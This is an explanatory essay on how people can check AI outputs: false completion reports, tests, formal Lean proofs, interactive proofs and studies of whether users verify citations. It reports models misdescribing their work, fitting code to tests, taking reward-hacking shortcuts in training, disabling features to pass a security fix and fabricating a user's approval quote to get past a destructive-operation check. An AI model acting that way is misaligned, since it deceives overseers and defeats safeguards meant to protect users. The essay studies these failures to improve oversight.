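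OpenAI also had software read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The software flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On an internal set of examples, 81% of its flags were right and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in that internal set, a larger share of the flags in ordinary use will be false alarms.

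A model can also misreport a large share of its failures even when few of its reports are false. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, fails at 50 and reports 20 of those failures as successes. Only 2% of its reports are false, but m is 40%, which is too high for a rater in the running example to act on the model's reports.

The results depend on what researchers count as deception. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research says it adopted a stricter definition for an impossible programming task after the system card was published. Rates from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, and even one group's figures for the same model can change when its definition changes.

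In one developer's tests, newer models seem to report their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) that put the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If test reports were dishonest at these rates, a reported pass would give p = 0.41 for Sonnet 4.6 and p = 0.68 for Fable 5, which is close to the 0.71 for an observed pass.

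The results from everyday work were less favorable. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer restrictions as Mythos 5, and the June card also covers its use inside the company. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card draws on 886 sessions and describes six recurring kinds of failure. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The list doesn't show how common these failures are, but it does show that a model can score well on one honesty test and still make unfounded reports elsewhere.

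Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports that the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were less likely than previous models to falsely claim they had completed tasks. Without telling the user, they still sometimes used answers that had leaked into their programming environment, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic also describes a case in which software required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, but the case shows that a check provides little protection if it accepts a statement of approval without confirming that the user gave it. The same is true of a check that looks only for the words "all tests pass".

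These measurements are more useful if models behave the same way in ordinary use as they do in tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this is uncertain for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a reading of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the model's reports might be less honest outside the audit, or no different.

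### Telling the model what counts as finished

Some false claims of completion may arise because nobody told the model what completion means. Bronder's text adventure tests this cleanly because the game software always tracks the true state of the game. The player, a model called GLM-5.2, explored a network of places with a limited budget and looked for a target site. It could win only by naming that site together with the right token. Otherwise it could stop by declaring the quest complete, unreachable or undecided. Since a win ended the game automatically, every declaration of completion was false.

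In 59 winnable games on six maps, the player gave 18 false verdicts, mostly claims of completion. Bronder then added one sentence to the opening instructions, explaining that only naming the target site with its token completes the quest and that declaring completion does not. In 58 more games on the same maps, the player gave no false verdicts.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
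| Games | 59 | 58 |
| Games in which the player tried to name the site and token | 4 | 42 |
| Games that ended with the player's verdict | 43 | 10 |
| False verdicts | 18 | 0 |
| Wins | 0 | 0 |

With the sentence, the player kept trying possible answers, often until the budget ran out, when it would otherwise have stopped and announced a result. It was no more successful. Only ten games with the sentence ended in a verdict. None of those verdicts was false, but that is statistically compatible with a false-verdict rate as high as 26%. The experiment also cannot show whether such a sentence would suppress true claims of completion, because the game had none.

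The available verdicts also seem to matter. In an earlier series, the recording software accepted only "complete" and "unreachable", and 22 of 40 games ended with a claim of completion. After Bronder added "incomplete" as an option, completion claims fell to 7 of 40 on the same maps, and 28 games ended as "incomplete". The model's provider may have changed something between the two series, so the new option may not explain the whole difference. Bronder also leaves open whether "incomplete" was an accurate judgement or just a safe choice, since nothing in the game could prove it wrong.

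This result comes from one model in one artificial game, but both changes are easy to try on programming tasks. A user could define the task as finished when the final version of the program passes every test in a named file, and ask the model to list any tests it did not run. "Finished" then has a definite meaning that a rater can check against a log. More time alone may not help. On the maps where the target was close, the player's false verdicts rose from one in ten games to four in ten and then six in ten as Bronder increased its budget.

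### What the tests can miss

Even an accurate report that a program passed its tests is only as informative as the tests. If one third of programs are correct and all of those pass, the probability that a passing program is correct is 0.91 when the tests catch 95% of wrong programs, 0.50 when they catch half, and 0.38 when they catch 20%.

More tests don't necessarily catch more wrong programs. A thousand tests of the survey program that vary only the margin of error would never check the correction for small populations. Some tests run code without checking its output, so they pass unless the program crashes.

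Programmers can estimate the strength of a set of tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. This method, called mutation testing, works best for slips such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The planted faults are usually small changes to the existing code, so they reveal less about whether the tests would catch a misunderstanding, such as using a formula for national opinion polls in a company with 2,000 employees.

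Misunderstandings are a particular problem when the model writes both the program and its tests. Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong programs in the running example contain slips, and the tests catch 80% of these. The other 100 rest on a misunderstanding that the model repeats in its tests, so the tests catch none of them. Then 120 wrong programs pass alongside the 100 correct ones, and an observed pass gives p = 0.45. A rater who believed that these tests catch 80% of all wrong programs would approve all 220 programs that pass.

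The rater can avoid part of this problem by taking the expected results from somewhere else, such as a worked example in a textbook or an older program that people trust. A single published example with a small population would have exposed the error in the survey program. If the rater asks the same model for more tests, their expected results may contain the same mistake.

### Code fitted to the tests

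A program can also pass its tests because the model wrote it to satisfy them rather than to do the task. The simplest such program gives the right results for the tested cases and fails on others. Training that rewards passing tests will reinforce such programs.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this tendency in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these tests, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. In one version, based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some of these passes may not have been attempts to cheat, because a model might think the tests reflect the user's wishes better than the instructions do. But a rater who saw only the passes would have thought that GPT-5 had followed the instructions.

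In the running example, fitting code to the tests does the same damage as false reports. If the model alters 30% of the programs that would have failed so that they pass without being correct, 48 more wrong programs pass and p is 0.53. But the rater can't recover the lost information by reading a log or repeating the run, because these programs really do pass. To distinguish them from correct programs, the rater would have to read the code or run tests that the model has not seen.

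Developers face this problem when they use automatic checks in training. Partway through training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for unintended shortcuts. An audit found that around half of the environments in which the model learned to operate a computer encouraged or allowed these shortcuts. Anthropic removed these environments from later training. It had tested new environments before using them, but with older, less capable models that missed some of the shortcuts.

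The share of wrong programs that a set of tests catches can fall when a more capable model replaces the one the tests were designed for. More capable models do not always cheat more, since Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. But it still took unintended shortcuts about 15% of the time on new computer tasks.

A model may also openly meet a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to apply the fixes from a security review. The model disabled every feature of the product and marked each one to be turned on again once the fixes were done. The developer wrote that it had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". The product would have passed a test that looked only for the original security holes, but testing its features or using it for a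 minute would have revealed the problem immediately.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, which developers used for years to compare models, is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests to decide whether a proposed fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. It found that 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required specific implementation details, and others checked for extra functions, that the problem description did not mention. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the share across all 500 is probably lower.

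Such faults make both outcomes less informative. Suppose the tests in the running example still catch 80% of wrong programs but also reject half of the correct ones. Then 50 correct and 40 wrong programs pass, so p after a pass falls from 0.71 to 0.56. The rater rejects the 50 correct programs that failed, so the rater is right about 210 of the 300 programs, down from 260.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the accepted solution will reproduce details the problem doesn't state, while a model that solves the problem afresh may not. A pass is then partly a sign of memory, which doesn't help a rater whose own problem is new.

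Even tests without these faults cover only part of what makes a code change acceptable. The people who maintain a project also care whether they can understand the new code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it changes anything nobody asked to change. *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project.

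A manager who needs one sample size may not care about any of this as long as the number is right. A company that will use and change the program for years has more reason to want a maintainer's opinion. Getting that opinion takes longer than running the tests, and it is partly a matter of taste, so two maintainers may disagree about a change that passes every test.

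## Calculations and formal proofs

A rater can sometimes confirm an answer completely with far less work than it took to find. Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries dividing by each prime number in order won't find a factor until the 23rd division, by 83. If a model answers "83 × 97", the rater can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing whether the model divided, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or guessed.

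Many logic puzzles have answers that are easier to check than to find. Suppose a host wants a guest list that satisfies four rules: Anna or Ben comes, Anna comes only if Clara does, Ben and Clara don't both come, and Clara comes only if Dev does. The list "Anna, Clara and Dev" satisfies all four. With fifty possible guests there are more than a quadrillion possible lists, but a proposed list still needs only one check per rule.

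A working list is hard evidence that a solution exists, because nobody could produce one if no solution existed. Training a model on approval does no harm here, since only a real solution gets approved.

### When the answer is that there is none

A fifth rule, that Anna and Ben come together or not at all, makes the puzzle insoluble. One of the two must come, so both do. But if Anna comes, Clara must too, and Clara can't come with Ben. This proof is short because the rules contradict each other directly. No known method gives every insoluble puzzle a proof of manageable length, so a rater who reads "there is no solution" may have to repeat the whole search. Some claims that something doesn't exist are easier to check. Trial division takes 24 steps to show that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, but for large primes mathematicians know proofs much shorter than trial division.

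The evidence is therefore one-sided. Suppose the running example consists of 300 puzzles, and the 100 correct answers are 60 working solutions and 40 true statements that no solution exists. The 200 wrong answers all say that no solution exists, because a false solution would fail a check immediately. A rater who checks the solutions approves those 60. Among the other 240 answers, p is only one sixth, so the rater rejects them all. The rater judges 260 of the 300 answers correctly, but rejects 40 correct answers that the model had no easy way to prove.

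Calling an answer "smallest" or "best" also implies that no smaller or better one exists. The manager in the survey example asked for the smallest sample that gives a margin of 3 percentage points. With the correction for small populations, a sample of 697 employees gives a margin of 2.997 points, so 697 is enough. The rater can rule out every smaller sample by checking only 696, which gives 3.0002 points, because a smaller random sample is never more precise. In most problems, checking one alternative doesn't rule out all the others.

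### What redoing the arithmetic leaves out

The arithmetic in the answer to the manager, 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03², is right. The manager chose the 0.03, 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is safe because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. But the manager has to trust the model that the formula is the right one. It ignores the company's size, so the manager would survey 371 more people than necessary and get a margin of about 2 points instead of 3.

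Another unstated assumption is that everyone replies. If only 60% do, the company must invite 1,162 people to hear from 697. Even then, the result could be very inaccurate if supporters of a four-day week are more likely to reply, and no arithmetic in the answer would reveal this.

In other calculations, the weak point is an input. Suppose a model writes that a new tool will save $1.92 million a year because 2,000 employees will each save half an hour a week, at $40 an hour for 48 weeks. The multiplication is right, but if the half hour is a guess and the true figure is ten minutes, the saving is $640,000. A rater with a few minutes would learn more by asking where the half hour came from than by redoing the multiplication.

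### How a proof assistant works

In mathematics, a long argument can be harder to check than any of its inputs. A proof assistant is software that checks every step, and Lean is the one most popular among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

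An author writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, then gives instructions for proving it. Lean expands these into a complete proof, in which each step applies a fixed rule to definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. For example, the theorem could be that 8,051 is the product of two whole numbers above 1. The proof supplies 83 and 97, and the kernel checks the multiplication. If the author supplied 83 and 96, the kernel would reject the proof.

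The rater therefore doesn't have to trust the author or read the proof. The author can be a person, an AI model or a program that tries steps at random, because the kernel rejects a bad step no matter who wrote it. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already checked.

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of effort to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

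The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, a kernel written independently by another programmer, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

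The developers have since added more kernels, described in de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind that proof is consistent. A bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause an error, so there is a second version in another programming language. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

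### What a person still has to check

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, points out that Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement somebody meant to prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural number. This version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

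Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be discovered. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. If a model could attach a valid proof of some easier theorem to every wrong answer, "checked in Lean" would leave p at one third.

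Definitions can hide the same problem. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. He thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it.

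The rater also needs the list of axioms, the statements that a proof assumes. A file that added the desired theorem as an axiom would pass the kernel, but Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory stays consistent when we also assume that infinitely many of a certain kind of very large infinite set exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines this known result. Few mathematicians would worry about a proof because it depends on that assumption.

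### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and is closely related to the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that it equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. A single zero anywhere else would refute the hypothesis, but a proof has to rule out zeros at infinitely many other points.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. He published no written version because such versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

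The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement is right. It belongs to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported success, and all obtained the same exported proof.
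3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several others accepted it.

The first check was unusually easy. The definition of the hypothesis takes two lines of Lean on top of Mathlib's zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of it 20 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so it could not have been tailored to this proof. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so the release had not changed the definition of the zeta function.

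The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. The five theorems include a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

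Once the proof was exported, checking it was quick. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche had declined the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions. Sutherland recorded this as no verdict, which is the safe way for a checker to fail.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. A bare report from such a tool would be little better evidence than the statement "all tests pass". But they published their results and logs, and other people repeated the work, so readers don't have to rely on the tool's report alone.

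On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The five theorem statements were identical to those in the original, so nobody had to examine their meaning again. Rubinstein repeated his checks, and by the next day six kernels had accepted the new version.

Checking has advanced much further than understanding. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. Mathematicians need the guide if they want to know why the hypothesis is true, but a rater can find out whether it is true without it.

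### When the argument is on paper

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. According to Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026), the expert Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo regards the draft as far from ready, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

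Reading such a draft once takes 94 working days at ten pages a day, and few people have the training to do it. AI models can find gaps much faster, but someone with that training still has to decide whether each reported gap is real and whether the author can repair it.

Short papers also need experts to check them. Within a day of releasing 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code.

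A formal proof doesn't necessarily show that the written proof it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written one. A reader can rely on such a Lean proof for the theorem it states, but not for the steps of the written proof.

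### Questions chosen at random

A rater can sometimes expose a false claim without reading a full proof, by asking questions whose answers the model can't prepare. Suppose a model says that two recordings differ, but they sound identical to the rater. The rater secretly tosses a coin to choose which one to play, then asks the model which it was, and repeats this ten times. If the recordings are identical, the model can only guess, and the probability that it will be right all ten times is 1/1,024. Ten right answers therefore give the rater good reason to believe that the recordings differ, even without hearing the difference.

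Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions chosen partly at random. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability. Around 1990, researchers proved that even the claim "this puzzle has no solution" has an interactive proof that the verifier can check quickly, although the prover may need enormous computing power.

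Random checks help most when they can detect an error anywhere in the claim. Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. If one of C's million entries is wrong, a rater who recalculates a random entry will almost certainly miss it. Freivalds' check instead takes a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If column j of C contains an error, changing the j-th entry of r changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of that entry's two possible values can make them equal. A wrong C therefore passes one check with probability at most one half, and ten independent checks with probability below 0.1%. Each check needs about three million multiplications, while multiplying A and B by the standard method needs a billion.

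In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) apply the idea to a person who questions a language model. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random exposes the violation with probability at least 1/J.

That can be a weak guarantee. If a schedule broke only one of 40 requirements, the organiser would need 119 independent random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, and would do better to check all 40 once. If a bad schedule always broke at least ten requirements, 11 random checks would be enough.

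Zhang and colleagues prove that a reviewer can limit the chance of accepting a false claim to a chosen level, under several conditions. The claim must be either true or false and must not change during the review. For each check that counts, there must be known limits on how often it passes a false claim, however the model responds, and on how often the person carries it out wrongly. The reviewer must also set the standard for acceptance in advance, reject the claim if any check fails, and reject it by default if time runs out.

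Longer reviews also reject more true claims. If there is a 98% chance in each round, independent of the others, that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim has an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds and a 36% chance of surviving fifty. These percentages are hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues have no measured ones for human reviewers, because their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer. The answers this reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

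Ordinary conversations rarely meet the conditions. If the manager asked why the model used its formula, the model could reply with another fluent paragraph, and nobody knows how often that would satisfy a manager when the formula is wrong. Zhang and colleagues use such questions to guide later checks but don't count the answers as evidence.

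## Whether raters check

A false citation or test report lowers the model's reward only if somebody checks it. Researchers have measured how often people in experiments look at sources, how often users question answers in real conversations, and how often scholars say they verify references. The figures range from below 10% to almost 90%, mostly because the studies count different things as a check.

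### Checks recorded in experiments

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how far they trusted each answer. Some participants got answers with one or five numbered citations, and could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. This figure overstates how often they checked the sources, because someone who sees an address has not necessarily read the page. But some participants may have had little reason to check because they already knew the answers to their questions.

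*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tracked whether people clicked on sources. Each of 308 participants did four tasks in which the AI's answer came with sources, and they clicked at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases (26%). Of the participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked in every task and account for more than half of the 318 cases. Participants answered more accurately when they clicked, but they chose when to do so, and the sources in this experiment mostly contained the right answer.

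In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 paid participants each judged eight claims with the help of an AI system, which labelled every claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two documents the system had used were one click away in the same window. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

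Participants opened fewer documents when the system also explained itself. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage:

| | Participants who opened all the evidence | Use of correct AI verdicts | Use of incorrect AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
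| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, so there is no sign that less checking led to worse decisions here. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so participants could often spot a mismatch between quotation and verdict without opening the documents themselves. This works only if the quotations are genuine and fairly chosen. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

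Participants' self-reports don't reveal the drop in checking. Those without an explanation reported using the evidence in 68% of decisions, and those with one reported using it in 71% or 65%, depending on the kind of explanation. People who read a quotation inside an explanation may reasonably feel that they have used the evidence even though they haven't checked it.

Even with the documents so close, the participants accepted more than a third of the incorrect verdicts. At their average rates, a rater in the running example would approve 73 of the 100 correct answers and 71 of the 200 wrong ones. That rater would be right 202 times out of 300, compared with 200 for one who rejects everything. The comparison is a little unfair, since half of the verdicts in the experiment were correct and people would probably accept fewer if they knew only a third were.

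Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why their participants looked at the evidence much more often than people in earlier experiments. Participants didn't have to leave the page, the explanations referred to the documents, and a fact-checking task may itself encourage care. In an earlier experiment they cite, which used health questions, people clicked on sources only about 7% of the time, so high stakes alone don't seem to be enough to make people check.

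### Questions in real conversations

Biswas and Lin examined how ordinary users replied to AI answers, rather than how people behave in an experiment, where they know that somebody is studying their judgement. The conversations took place from 2023 to 2025, and users had either shared them publicly or agreed to have them collected. A language model classified each of 368,644 replies as accepting the answer if the user carried on without comment, checking it if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or challenging it if the user disputed it or proposed a correction. Checks and challenges together made up 28.7% of the replies.

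A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

The 28.7% could be far above or below the share of answers that users verified. The records don't show clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up a claim and found it correct would count as accepting it. The figure also excludes answers that received no reply. A user who asks "are you sure?" counts as checking, although the only response comes from the model that made the claim.

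As with the clicks, a minority of users did much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the model in at least 71% of their replies. Such conversations were more common when the user wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%). This may be because a user who runs a suggested command finds out at once whether it works, whereas faults in a polished paragraph are usually harder to notice.

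The answers in these conversations invoked an authority far more often than they gave a web address that a reader could inspect. Biswas and Lin also found that answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than other answers to contain an address.

A small audit suggested that only two thirds of the appeals to authority the software detected were real, which would lower the ratio of appeals to addresses from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some platforms may also have shown users links that the released records don't preserve. Even so, a rating scheme that credited answers for sounding sourced would mostly reward those with nothing to check.

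Links did not seem to make users less likely to question an answer. After adjustment for topic, length and platform, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high after answers with a web address as after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.86 times as high. This doesn't show that links cause scrutiny, because models may add links mainly to the kinds of claim that people tend to question.

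### What researchers say, and what they publish

Scholars have more reason than most users to check a reference, since their names are on the paper. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied how invented references get past them. It measured how often models produce such references, searched published papers for them, and surveyed researchers about their habits.

They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and searched for the titles in scholarly databases and on the web. Of 331,809 references, 50.3% had no close match. This share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. It also varied by field, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, and by claimed publication date, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025.

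The instructions made fabrication more likely because they required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list. A model that could not produce enough real references had to invent some to comply. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The rates therefore show how much invented material a careless author could have received, but they are a poor guide to what a current model with a working search tool would produce.

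Invalid references were much rarer in published papers. Xu and colleagues used the same software to check 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. More than half were real. The assistants confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all references. They could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 had seriously wrong details. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

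The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the earlier figure includes years before ChatGPT existed, so people apparently produce untraceable references without AI too. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. This suggests that authors repeatedly pasted the entry without comparing it with the paper.

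The survey had 94 usable responses. Xu and colleagues excluded three others because the respondents said they often copied references without checking them but also said they verified every detail.

| Who answered | What they said | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 users of AI tools | They always verify an AI-supplied reference, even if it looks perfect | 65 | 86.7% |
| 84 authors | They check every time that a cited paper contains the claim | 48 | 57.1% |
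| All 94 respondents | They have copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it | 39 | 41.5% |
| 30 peer reviewers | They skim the reference list or don't check it at all | 23 | 76.7% |
| 30 peer reviewers | They have rarely or never followed a link to see whether a cited paper exists | 15 | 50.0% |

A summary elsewhere cites an unnamed 2026 survey in which 87% of researchers always verify, 42% copy references unchecked, and 77% of reviewers don't check thoroughly. Those are this survey's figures, rounded. Omitting the denominators makes them look more reliable than they are, since the 77% is based on 30 people. Two thirds of those who admitted to copying said they did it rarely.

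Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence, citing the gap between the 86.7% and the 41.5%. The same person could truthfully give both answers, since one question was about references from an AI tool and the other about ready-made entries from the internet. But it is hard to reconcile 87% of respondents always checking with the experiments by Ding and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, in which participants looked at no source for most of the answers they received. Nobody observed the researchers checking their own papers, though they may well be more careful than paid participants answering trivia.

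The reviewers' answers are more believable because they are unflattering. Of the reviewers who looked at references, 28 said they wanted to know whether the authors had missed important work, and only ten said they checked whether the cited papers existed. Twenty-four of the 30 had never suspected a submission of containing a fake reference.

Models may be too unreliable to check references for people who won't. Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached 56% by calling almost every reference invalid.

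The score is strangely far below chance, since reversing every verdict would have been right 62% of the time. The choice of references may partly explain this. Some invalid entries could have been real papers with a wrong title, which look familiar, while a valid but obscure paper looks invented. The search function, which ran through an intermediary service, may also not have worked fully. The result shows that a model's unaided impression of a reference is a bad check, but it doesn't rule out that models that actually search can check references well. In Ali and Elawady's small test, a newer model flagged all ten non-existent works.

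### Citations that nobody opens

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned which participants saw citations and whether those citations were relevant to the answer. The relevant citations came from a web search for the answer's text. The random ones came from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might have cited a page about tax.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and one citation raised it about as much as five. When participants had looked at the address of a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, which is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This comparison is based on few answers, and people who look at addresses may be less trusting to begin with.

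Training often uses people's choices between two answers rather than their trust in a single answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such choices from ordinary users. They asked their own questions, received answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and could vote for the better one. Across 12,652 votes, users favoured longer answers and answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209 for citations. If that coefficient is per standard deviation, as is usual in such models, a lead of one standard deviation in citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

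For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra approval as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users who read the pages would presumably have rated down both irrelevant and contradictory citations.

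These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in ways that the analysis doesn't capture. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also reports that, in a reanalysis of the votes, the number of citations had no significant effect when both answers cited at least one news source. Neither the quality of the news sources nor their political leaning made a significant difference. Ding's participants likewise trusted one citation as much as five, so having at least one citation may matter more than having many.

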